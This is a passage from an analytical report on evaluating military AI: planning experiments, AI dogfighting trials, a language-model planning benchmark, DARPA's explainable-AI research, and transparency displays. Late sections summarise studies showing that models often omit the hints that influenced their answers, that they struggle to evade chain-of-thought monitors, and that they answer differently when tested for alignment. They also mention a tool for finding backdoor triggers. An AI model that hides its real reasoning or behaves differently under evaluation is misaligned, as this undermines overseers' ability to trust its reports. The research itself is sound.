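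Claude's account is compatible with accuracy "on a par" with humans, because the humans' plans presumably had flaws too. But at the same error rate, generating more options produces more invalid ones. If 70% of 6,000 options are valid, someone has to find the 1,800 that are not.

### How much weight the 97% can bear

The task in DASH 3 was harder because the software had to put together whole courses of action, taking account of risk, fuel, timing, routes and supporting forces. Henley does not name the people who judged the plans, explain how they decided that a plan was viable, give the number of plans, or say whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

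The best system still very likely beat these people at this task, unless the judging was skewed. Suppose the numbers were small, with 29 viable plans out of 30 for the system and 12 out of 25 for the humans. The humans' true rate could then lie anywhere from 28% to 69%, and even the top of that range is well below the bottom of the system's.

The 97% figure is less reliable because it belongs to the best of seven teams' tools. If all seven tools had a true viability rate of 90% and each produced 30 plans, there would be about a three-in-four chance that at least one tool produced at least 29 viable plans (97%). The winner's score would then overstate how well it would do next time. Testing the winner again on new problems would correct for this.

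The humans' unusual handicaps are a bigger problem with this comparison than the choice to set the best machine against typical humans. That choice is defensible, because the Air Force could install the best tool at every desk but could not put its best planner there. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the Air Force team in charge, said the scenario deliberately took the participants outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to use unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data.

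Humans and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the 97% system had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the narrative parts into a form its software could use. In a real crisis somebody would have to do this preparation quickly, and the times compared do not seem to include it. Forgetting what was in the briefing is a real human weakness, though, and it is fair to credit the software for avoiding it. The 48% is best read as the performance of people trained mostly in air operations, working under stress on unfamiliar problems. The comparison does not show how a practised crew would perform on familiar work.

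The most awkward omission is weather, which the simulation could not fully represent. The organisers introduced its effects by hand, such as a closed airfield or a delay. Conditions such as cloud over a target had caused problems for the software two months earlier, and the published results therefore give little reason to think that the developers had fixed that weakness. Ohlund also said that the team saw no hallucinations, but even the best system's plans failed 3% of the time, so the systems still made errors.

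Later experiments have combined the steps. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes one in May 2026, in which the Air Force ran software for all three DASH tasks in sequence. Errors can accumulate across such a sequence. If each of three steps is right 97% of the time, the errors are independent and nobody catches them, about 91% of plans will contain no errors. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for producing an executable plan, and under the same assumptions the share would fall to 67% over 13 steps.

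The operators in that experiment also acted as expert evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them and changing the software in response to their comments. This is a good way to improve the software, but it makes for a poor measurement because the developers are tuning the tools to the people who judge them. One captain said that a team could complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that researchers collected workload data in the next DASH experiment, held in July, but gives no accuracy figure.

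### From the simulator to a real F-16

Air combat is easier to score than a plan, but live trials cost far more, so DARPA's ACE program tested mostly in simulators. In its AlphaDogfight Trials in 2020, the winning AI agent defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated fight. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies in ACE, describes agents that completed millions of simulated dogfights a day. Before a live flight, the company expected an agent to shoot down its opponent in more than 90% of offensive matches and to lose fewer than 10% of defensive ones.

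With that many trials, sampling error is negligible. The remaining error comes from differences between the simulator and the aircraft, which running more simulated fights will not reveal.

In December 2022, DARPA and the Air Force flew agents from four developers in the X-62A, the program's modified F-16. The opponents and weapons were simulated. Ryan Hefron, the ACE program manager, said in DARPA's news release that the flights raised no major issues but showed "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Hefron did not specify the differences.

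One problem Shield AI describes from its early flights is that test pilots found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule that tied closing speed to the distance from the target. Engineers added this rule to the training, and precision and safety improved. The agent had presumably learned to rush because rushing helped it win in the simulator, so its simulated win rate would not have revealed the problem.

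The X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Officials said the AI agents "performed well in general" but withheld the win-loss record for national security reasons, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Hefron argued that asking who won would miss much of what the team had tested. That is fair, since a large part of the purpose was to show that an AI agent could fly such manoeuvres safely, but outsiders still don't know how often the agents won.

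According to a DARPA video, the X-62A never broke human norms for safe flight, but that record reflects the agent, a protective system and a safety pilot working together. The protective system, first proven in the 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. The Air Current reports that when the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. The number of times the system cut in per flight hour would be a better measure of the agent alone.

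Another difficulty is that the software kept changing. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Rapid repair was one of the program's strengths, but it also means that the flights tested a series of related systems, so a success on the first flight is only weak evidence about the version that flew last.

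The tests also left out conditions that matter in war. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, lists real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and missions other than air-to-air combat. The Air Force has since begun testing with real-world sensors. In 2026, AI agents used data from an infrared sensor pod to carry out 27 intercepts over eight X-62A flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Even if every intercept fully succeeded, the true failure rate could still be about 10%. The effective sample is also smaller than 27, because intercepts on the same flight share much of their weather and software.

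### Language models as military planners

The DASH problems came with a short briefing and tables of weapon data, but staff planning often starts from long documents that are incomplete and partly contradictory. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) tested 20 language models on such material. For each of ten invented crises, the models received ten to twelve staff documents and had to write a mission analysis of up to 3,000 words, the brief in which a staff sets out its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a course of action. Another language model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements written by experts.

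The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across models, briefs met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that depended on combining several facts, and 33% of those that the model had to infer. Models were good at restating the constraints on an operation but much worse at working out what the commander would need to know before the next decision, where they met 31% of the requirements. Having the models reason for longer made no consistent difference.

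About 60% of the failures were omissions. For example, one document named seven partner governments in a table. A model cited that table three times in its brief but wrote only of "willing regional partners". Such omissions are a problem for any scheme in which the operator accepts or rejects what the system proposes, because there is no wrong sentence to reject. The experts had also drawn up a list of outright mistakes in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, and the models made about four of these per brief.

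It is unknown whether 62% is good by human standards. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, because a planning team takes a week or more to write one. The score is also much lower than the 97% from DASH 3, but the two hardly conflict. A plan can be viable even if its writers overlooked a good deal, and MA-Bench counts everything they overlooked.

The study was more careful than the DASH reports about its sample and its judges. It treated the ten scenarios as the sample, rather than the more than 1,000 briefs the models wrote, which gave margins of about eight points either way on its weighted score. With margins that wide, the scores can separate the top of the ranking from the bottom but not one model from the next. To check the grading, four trained planners independently marked the same 190 items. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance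 and 1 is perfect, and they split two against two on 26 items. The automated grader agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. If trained planners differ this much over written pass-or-fail requirements, the DASH 3 judges may well have differed over what makes a plan viable, and another panel could have produced a figure noticeably different from 97%.

One result shows how an average can hide a gap in coverage. A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs in mid-sentence without explanation, all of them on two of the ten crises. On the remaining material, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5, which came third. A staff that had tested it only on the other eight crises would not have seen the problem.

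Two systems can both be right 70% of the time and still need different handling. Suppose one has a 70% chance of solving any given problem, while the other always solves the same 70% of problems and always fails on the rest. Asking the first system three times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy to 78%, provided the runs are independent and there are only two possible answers. Repetition doesn't help the second system, and its consistency might even reassure an operator. But its failures follow a pattern, so testers could identify them and warn people. A useful test would therefore separate variation between runs on the same problem from variation between problems.

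The model itself can also change between testing and use. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on military decisions and found that reliability depended heavily on how degraded the available information was and on how far engineers had compressed the model to fit limited hardware. An army might well test the full model at headquarters and then put a compressed copy in a vehicle, in which case the test score would not measure the reliability of the copy the operator uses.

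Being tested may be another condition that changes a model's answers. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports this effect. If the effect is common, a model's answers in an evaluation may be a poor guide to its advice in a real headquarters, however many scenarios the testers use.

### Proof as an alternative to sampling

After the 2023 dogfights, James Valpiani, the commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, told Breaking Defense that there was no pathway to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning, whose reasoning can be opaque. One response is to run more tests. Another is the kind of proof that DARPA's CLARA program requires, which in principle covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including those no tester thought of.

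CLARA combines two kinds of AI with opposite weaknesses. Machine learning can handle a wide range of messy data but is hard to explain or verify. Automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions from explicit facts and rules, is easy to inspect but works poorly on large problems and in situations its rules do not fit. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, teams in the program are to arrange components of both kinds in a hierarchy that combines the outputs of several models into one answer. A second group of teams is to build a software library with common data formats and interfaces so that different teams' components work together.

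The weapon-matching mistake from DASH 2 shows how this could help. In a hypothetical version, one learned model identifies a vehicle in an image as a mobile radar, and another estimates the cloud cover over it. A rule states that an infrared-guided weapon needs a clear view of its target. The reasoning component combines the three, rules out the infrared weapon, picks a radar-guided one and lists its steps. As long as the rule is in place and the cloud estimate is right, the system cannot make the mistake Claude gave as an example on any target or any night, a guarantee that testers could never establish by sampling.

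However, the proof guarantees the conclusion only if its premises are true. The logic adds no errors of its own, but it doesn't correct errors in the inputs. If a learned model mistakes a school bus for a mobile radar, the proof is still valid but the recommendation is terrible. If a plan depends on five outputs from learned models, each right 98% of the time, all five may be right only about 90% of the time.

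Rules can also be missing. The DASH 2 developers did not allow for cloud in two weeks of coding, and they might just as easily have left it out of a set of rules. The system would then have produced a valid proof that the infrared weapon met every listed condition, even though none of them covered cloud. Somebody also has to specify what counts as a good plan, so it matters who wrote the specification, just as it matters who judged viability in DASH 3.

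Similar limits apply to proofs about the learned models themselves. Researchers can sometimes prove that no change smaller than a certain size will alter the label a classifier gives an image. Such a proof would rule out errors like the one in which an invisible distortion turned Launchbury's panda into a gibbon, provided the distortion was within the size limit. It would not show that the original label was right, or that the classifier could cope with fog or camouflage.

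A reasoning program must also work fast enough to be useful, since an officer with 20 seconds to decide cannot use a proof that takes an hour to find. The number of combinations the program has to consider can grow explosively with the number of facts and rules, so CLARA requires methods that are computationally tractable and scale to large problems. Trials remain necessary, and CLARA's first phase includes benchmarks against state-of-the-art systems. If the approach works, testers could use fewer trials to check whether the system combines its facts correctly and more to check whether the facts and rules are right.

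## Explanations: what DARPA's Explainable AI program built and found

The proofs that CLARA requires list the rules and facts behind a conclusion, but a neural network has no such list. From 2017 to 2021, DARPA's Explainable AI program (XAI) looked for other ways to explain what learned models do, and its teams tested the explanations on thousands of people. The explanations helped some users, most clearly those who had an hour or more to study them. In one large experiment, though, they seem to have worked mainly by making people more suspicious of the AI in general, which is less useful than helping them tell which of its answers are wrong.

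### From explanation to correct use

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes how explanations were supposed to help. An explainable model makes a recommendation and keeps some record of how it got there. An explanation interface turns that record into words, pictures or charts. The user reads them and forms a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves and when it fails. With a better mental model, the user should do better at the task and trust the system to the right degree.

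Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed. For example, a user might like an explanation and still be unable to predict what the system will do. The program therefore measured the steps separately. Researchers asked users how satisfying an explanation was, had them predict what the system would do in new situations, scored their performance on the task, and checked whether they knew when to trust the system.

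Eleven teams built explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory acted as evaluator. The laboratory planned to compare people who received explanations with people who used the same system without them. Other groups would get partial explanations or a conventional system. The comparison within the same system matters most because an explainable model may be more or less accurate than a conventional one, and that difference alone could change how well people perform.

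DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. An intelligence analyst would read an explanation before deciding whether to pursue a recommendation. An operator of autonomous vehicles would review explanations after the mission and use them to decide what to delegate next time. The operator's task is easier in one respect, because it doesn't require reading explanations while the vehicle is moving.

### Three ways to explain a learned model

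DARPA suspected that the most accurate methods, such as deep neural networks, tend to be the hardest to explain. The program funded three strategies for overcoming this trade-off.

*Interpretable models* have a structure that people can follow. A team led by the University of Texas at Dallas worked with cutset networks, a family of probability models that let a computer calculate answers efficiently. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) describes one such system for videos of kitchen tasks. A classifier first labels the actions, objects and locations in each stretch of video, and a cutset network learns how those labels relate to the true ones over time. If a user asks whether the person cut the orange on the plate, the software splits the question into "cut", "orange" and "plate", finds the segments most likely to contain all three, and displays a score for each part. A user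 who sees high scores for "cut" and "plate" but a low one for "orange" might suspect that the fruit was a lemon. But the scores don't explain why the classifier took it for an orange, and CLARA's proofs have the same gap.

*Deep explanation* keeps the neural network and tries to interpret its internal activity. Raytheon BBN's system for answering questions about images matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels. When those neurons are active during a decision, the software can write "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". It can also highlight the relevant part of the image, retrieve similar training images and show why it ruled out other answers. Because the written explanation draws on activity inside the network, it plausibly describes the real computation. It may still be incomplete, because the network might also have relied on the road under the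 bicycle through neurons that nobody had labelled. Gunning and Aha mention a riskier option, which is to train a second network to write explanations without identifying the features the first one used. The second network could easily learn what people normally write about bicycles without learning how the first network recognised one.

In *model induction*, researchers treat the system as a black box and experiment on it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team led by Charles River Analytics did this with game-playing agents. The team described each situation using features a player would recognize, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map, then changed one feature at a time and recorded what the agent did. They used the results to build a separate causal model of the agent's choices. This model could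 then supply counterfactuals, statements about what the agent would have done if something had been different.

In the team's first attempt, the agent played the Atari game *Amidar* about as well as a person and seemed to dodge enemies cleverly, but the explanations made no sense. After much debugging, the team began to suspect that the problem was the agent. When they removed enemies, moved the player, or marked parts of the board as already visited, its score collapsed each time. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations, and it had no general rule for choosing between moves for the explanations to describe. Revealing this kind of weakness is a useful by-product of the method, because a commander would want to know about it before delegating anything to an agent.

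In the team's later study, players fought a small battle in *StarCraft II* and could choose when to use an AI helper. The researchers had sabotaged the helper so that it failed in about a third of the enemy waves. One hidden rule made it stop attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. After studying the explanations, players understood the helper better and scored higher. Some learned to lure enemies out of the bottom left quadrant so that the helper would keep working. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement without the explanations.

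This is the program's most encouraging result for calibrated trust, since players learned when to rely on the AI and changed what they did. But the conditions favored success. An experimenter led each player through a tutorial and had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them. Unlike the *Amidar* agent's natural failures, these failures also followed short rules that the researchers had planted, so a short and true explanation existed.

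Even with this help, players' wrong ideas about the AI were hard to correct. Some saw a few failures and no longer wanted to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail in that way. Many treated the AI as a person, with remarks such as "It is scared of the big enemies." An officer who thinks of software this way will expect it to make the mistakes a person would make.

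### Heat maps and selected examples

Much of the program's work concerned images, where two methods of explanation are especially common. One is the heat map, or saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the classifier's answer. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) describes one way to make one. Software covers parts of the image with a random mask and records the probability the classifier then gives its original label. It repeats this with 1,000 masks and averages them, giving more weight to the masks that left the label probable. The hot areas of the map are the pixels that were usually visible when the label was probable.

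Explanation by examples instead shows the user a few training images. A team at Rutgers University chose them by a method called Bayesian Teaching, which scores each possible set of examples like this:

P(examples | AI's answer) ∝ P(AI's answer | examples) × P(examples)

The first term on the right is the probability that a learner who had seen only those examples would reach the AI's answer. The second represents a general preference for some sets of examples, such as smaller ones. A simple program simulates the human learner, so the quality of the examples depends on how closely that program resembles a person.

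*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested both methods. In one trial, participants saw a barn with a weathervane and had to predict whether the AI had called it a barn or a flagpole. The AI had chosen "flagpole", and the heat map gave a clue by showing the weathervane as hotter than the building. Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the AI would see what they saw. The table compares the 76 people who got no explanation with the 66 who got both heat maps and helpful examples. The last row is calculated from the first two.

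| Share of the AI's answers that people predicted | No explanation | Heat maps and examples |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the AI was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall, as tested (AI wrong in two-thirds of trials) | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Overall, if the AI were right 90% of the time | 80.0% | 75.4% |

The explanations helped overall only because the researchers had chosen so many images the AI misclassified. At these rates, the explanations would stop helping overall once the AI was right more than about 64% of the time, and few armies would want to field a classifier less accurate than that.

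Calculating *d′* from the group averages supports the same conclusion. It was 0.60 without explanations and 0.65 with them, so people became only slightly better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Most of the change was a shift towards expecting errors. These figures are rough, because averaging over many people can hide some real skill and predicting an AI's answer is not quite the same task as accepting or rejecting it. Still, a general warning that the AI makes many mistakes might have had much of the same effect.

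Across the whole experiment, heat maps helped people predict errors but made them worse at predicting correct answers. Compared with random examples, well-chosen examples helped people predict correct answers but made no significant difference in predicting errors.

The Rutgers team then tried the combination on doctors, in a study of X-rays for collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports results from only eight participants, seven radiology residents and one medical student. The team asked them whether they would certify the AI for images like the one on the screen. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right (72%) and declined in 39 of the 64 where it was wrong (61%).

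Folke and colleagues take this as evidence of appropriate trust, and the result is better than chance. It is weaker evidence that the explanations helped. Every case came with at least a heat map, so there were no cases without an explanation to compare against, and adding examples made no reliable difference. The doctors could have done as well by comparing the AI's diagnosis with their own. They seem to have largely done that, since they gave their agreement with its diagnosis as a reason in 16 of the 25 cases where they wrongly certified the AI.

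### The lessons from 12,700 participants

About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies across all teams, according to Turek's DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 did the experiments alone, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Such studies are good for detecting small effects, but their participants have little in common with an officer who knows the task and will be held responsible for the result.

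Turek's slides summarise the lessons without effect sizes, so the individual studies have to show how large and how general the effects were.

Users preferred AI systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions. This preference matters for adoption, but it is poor evidence that explanations improve decisions. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) found that explanations consistently made users more confident when they had correctly predicted how the system would perform. That is good only if explanations don't also make users more confident when their predictions are wrong. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), summarising the wider literature, cites work in which people preferred and trusted one decision aid even though they performed worse with it.

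Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help, but not so hard that they couldn't absorb the explanation. Druce and colleagues had limited success with an earlier *StarCraft II* scenario because its AI would have needed more explaining than a beginner could absorb in an hour. Military planning may well be too hard in the same way more often than not.

Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. *Can You Explain That?* (2019) reported this in a guessing game where an AI answered questions about a secret picture. A few correct explanations significantly helped players in rounds where most of the AI's answers were wrong. Operators need help when the AI is wrong, but this benefit shrinks as systems improve. If software is right 97% of the time, an explanation that helps only with errors is useful in three cases out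 of 100, while the operator spends time reading it in all 100.

The program also found that the effort of interpreting explanations could hurt performance, which matters most when time is short.

Some of the clearer gains went to developers. Turek describes a technique called Guided Zoom, in which software compares the evidence behind a classification with the evidence it relied on in training. On the task of telling similar aircraft apart, it raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9%, which removes about one error in nine, without an operator having to read anything. Another tool helped people find hidden triggers that an attacker had planted in a classifier, and people using it did better than the automated detectors of the time.

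### When explanations persuade

A common objection to explanations is that they persuade people without informing them. An experiment from long before XAI, described in the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), shows how. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) showed people 200 pictures of terrain and asked whether each one hid a camouflaged soldier, while a simulated decision aid gave its own answers. People who saw the aid make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was reliable, unless they were told why it might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when this was not warranted.

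The explanation in that study was true. It made the errors understandable, and people seem to have treated understandable errors as less serious. An officer who is told that "the software confuses shadows with people" should check pictures with shadows in them, but could just as easily feel reassured.

People may also skip the explanations that would help them most. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for non-experts, participants were less motivated to read an explanation when the AI's answer matched their expectations. One said they might "not even waste my time". This is a sensible way to save effort, but mistakes that the person and the AI share go unchecked. The doctors who certified wrong diagnoses because they agreed with them missed such shared mistakes even with the explanations in front of them.

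### After-action review for AI

*From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* describes how Dodge, Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University came to think that users needed a procedure as much as explanations.

An initial study had 124 people watch a simple game in which an AI-controlled tank chose which of four quadrants to attack. One group saw heat maps, another saw bars that broke down the rewards the AI expected from each action, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both described the AI's reasoning significantly better than the group that saw neither. Predictions of the AI's next move were erratic in every group, and participants showed no sign of improving over 14 decisions.

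The researchers suspected that the AI was part of the problem, because it had no coherent picture of its world for anyone to understand. They built a new agent that looked ahead by predicting the results of possible moves and displayed its predictions as a branching tree. In a study of 22 people, those who saw the tree made 48 comments that used the explanations to discuss the AI's reasoning, compared with 20 from those whose agent could not look ahead. But users still had to invent their own way of working through the tree.

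The US Army had faced a similar problem with people. In the 1970s it devised the after-action review, a structured discussion of what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what did happen and why. The Oregon State version, called After-Action Review for AI, has seven steps:

1. A facilitator defines the domain and its rules.
2. The facilitator explains what the AI is trying to achieve.
3. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen.
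4. The user identifies what actually happened.
5. The user describes why it happened.
6. The user writes down what they learned from that decision.
7. At the end, the user draws lessons from all the decisions together.

In practice, users also predict the AI's move before they see it. This keeps them from simply going along with whatever the AI does.

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested the review procedure on 65 people who knew strategy games but had never studied AI. Everyone saw the same explanations of the same losing game. The explanations contained ten flaws in the AI's reasoning, such as a prediction that two units would appear from a building that could make only one. Half followed the procedure, and the rest looked for problems however they liked.

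| | With the procedure (33 people) | Without it (32 people) | Effect size (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 | not given |
| Share of the ten flaws found | 23% | 8% | 1.12 (large) |
| Share of reports that identified a flaw | 18% | 12% | 0.51 (medium) |

People with the procedure found about three times as many flaws as people without it. Khanna and colleagues write that they were almost six times as likely to find any given flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. The share of reports that were correct also rose, which is impressive because people who report more problems normally raise more false alarms.

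They also missed more than three-quarters of the flaws, although the researchers had exaggerated some of them to make them easier to spot. The work was slow, with 10 to 40 minutes for each of the two decisions a person examined, and the group with the procedure took significantly longer. Some of that group's advantage may come from the extra time and from having to answer more questions on its forms. That might not matter to a squadron if the procedure is what gets people to spend the time.

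Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* quotes Alan Fern, who led the team, as saying that good tools are "only part of the story". Dodge and colleagues go further and treat explanation as a kind of education, in which users work through many cases to learn where an AI is weak. This suits decisions about delegation, since a staff could spend two days reviewing an agent's past choices before deciding which missions to give it. An officer facing a single recommendation could not do such a review at that point, but might benefit from having done one the month before.

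### What later reviews found

Later research, mostly on civilian tasks, gives little reason to think that other methods would have worked better for the program. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which people working with an AI did better than the AI alone, but explanations added no significant benefit over showing the AI's confidence scores. In another study it covers, people given a lot of information performed no differently from people given a little. It also cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance.

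The effect on trust is somewhat more dependable. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and users' trust in it. This can make trust better or worse calibrated, because good and bad systems can both be explained well.

The broadest evidence on performance is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to improve performance when the person was better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better, as the break-even formula for checking would predict. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

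Explanations may still be useful. The average over 106 experiments includes both helpful and bad explanations, and few of the participants had the hour of guided study that Druce and colleagues gave their players. But on balance, the evidence suggests that adding explanations to a display will not improve decisions.

### Fluent reasons and real ones

The XAI teams had to work hard to produce a single sentence about a bicycle, but a language model can write a page of reasons for any recommendation and then answer questions about it. This solves the problem Druce and colleagues had with putting explanations into words the user understands. It also increases the risk that the reasons have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

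Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the output. A heat map made with masks is at least tied to the classifier, because the program measures how the classifier's answers change when parts of the image are masked. A language model's written reasons aren't guaranteed to be tied to how it reached its answer. The model learned to write from text by people, who usually give sensible reasons, so it can produce sensible reasons for an answer it reached in some other way.

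Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models' accounts of their reasoning are faithful in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably made the difference, and a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The unfaithful accounts were longer on average than the faithful ones, so an officer should not take a thorough-looking explanation to be an honest one.

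Both models are now well out of date, and a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied harder tasks in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* and found that models had much more difficulty hiding what they were doing when they had to work through a problem in writing to solve it. Written reasoning may therefore be more informative for a complicated plan than for a quick choice between three drones.

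How much faithfulness matters depends on what the officer wants from the explanation. Suppose the rescue software recommends Drone 2 and gives as its reason that the drone's thermal camera can see through tonight's fog. The officer can check that claim against the camera's specifications and the weather report, and whether it is a good reason to send Drone 2 doesn't depend on whether it influenced the software. But to predict what the software will do tomorrow, the officer needs the real reason. If the software picked Drone 2 because it came first in the list, an officer who believes the stated reason will expect good choices in fog and may get bad ones.

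A staff can test for this without looking inside the model. They could reorder the list of drones, change nothing else, and ask again several times to allow for random variation. If the recommendation changes with the order but the written reasons never mention it, the reasons are unfaithful. Druce and colleagues used the same method on the *Amidar* agent, and both tests take place before the mission.

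## Displays of the system's goals, reasons, forecasts and confidence

An officer with 20 seconds can read only a few lines, so designers must choose what to show about the system. Researchers have tested several options in simulators where people manage uncrewed vehicles with help from fallible software. Displays of the software's reasoning have mostly improved decisions, chiefly by getting people to accept more correct advice. They have done little to help people catch wrong advice. Reports of the software's confidence have had less effect than one might expect.

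### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is how much a display shows of the system's goals, reasoning and expected outcomes. Many military studies of it use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. The model adapts an older theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and project what will happen next. It has three levels of information, which might look like this at the rescue desk:

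| Level | What it covers | What the officer might see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | Goal: find the pilot. Proposal: send Drone 2 to the valley. |
| 2 | Reasoning, including the constraints taken into account | Drone 2 is nearest, has the most fuel and carries a thermal camera. Factors used: distance, fuel, sensors. |
| 3 | Projected outcomes, with their likelihood and uncertainty | Arrives in 4 minutes and can search for 25. Chance of spotting the pilot: 70% in clear air, 30% in fog. |

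The officer's original screen gave three level 2 reasons but no list of factors. With the list, an alert officer might notice that fog was missing. The level 3 forecast makes the problem much more obvious, but the developers had little data on fog, so the forecast might be wrong too.

The levels are different kinds of information, and a display doesn't need all three. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough. They did not expect trust to rise with transparency, since learning more about an unreliable system should make people trust it less. Many later studies nevertheless count higher trust as a benefit.

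Early tests of the levels gave mixed results. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 45 students monitor a simulated robot that travelled with an infantry squad. Adding reasons and forecasts to the display did not significantly improve the students' answers to questions about the robot. Trust rose only in the group that saw the robot's status and reasoning without forecasts. In a later experiment with the robot, reported in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), each participant used every version of the display. People understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next state better when they also saw forecasts, but marking the uncertain information did not help further.

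*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, covers five early studies. It found that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding still more information sometimes worsened it.

### Experiments with uncrewed vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants direct several kinds of uncrewed vehicle with a software agent that offered a preferred plan and a backup for each mission. The agent was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Performance and trust rose with transparency, without an increase in workload or response time.

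According to Bhaskara's review, trust in that experiment rose only when the display included the agent's uncertainty. Showing uncertainty may increase trust, but not reliably. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, found that it could reduce both trust and perceived usability.

The same team's later experiment, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020), had people defend a base with a mixed team of vehicles. Participants performed better and calibrated their trust better when the display included the agent's reasoning and uncertainties, but they took longer to respond. The delay was small in the experiment, though it could matter a lot to an officer who would lose options by waiting.

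Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues (2021) found that greater transparency had the opposite effect on accuracy in a broadly similar task. It led people to reject fewer wrong recommendations and made them worse at telling right advice from wrong, according to the summary by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*.

One possible reason is that some errors are easier to find than others. If a plan ignores a commander's order, an operator who has read the order can spot the gap in the agent's reasons. An arithmetic error is harder to find because the operator has to redo part of the calculation.

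Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) varied reliability as well as transparency in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. In the study, 193 people each completed 120 missions with a recommender that was either 65% or 90% reliable. One display showed the recommender's final scores for each vehicle, and a more transparent one also showed how it had calculated them. To score a hit, participants had to accept a correct plan and correctly judge whether the information behind it was accurate.

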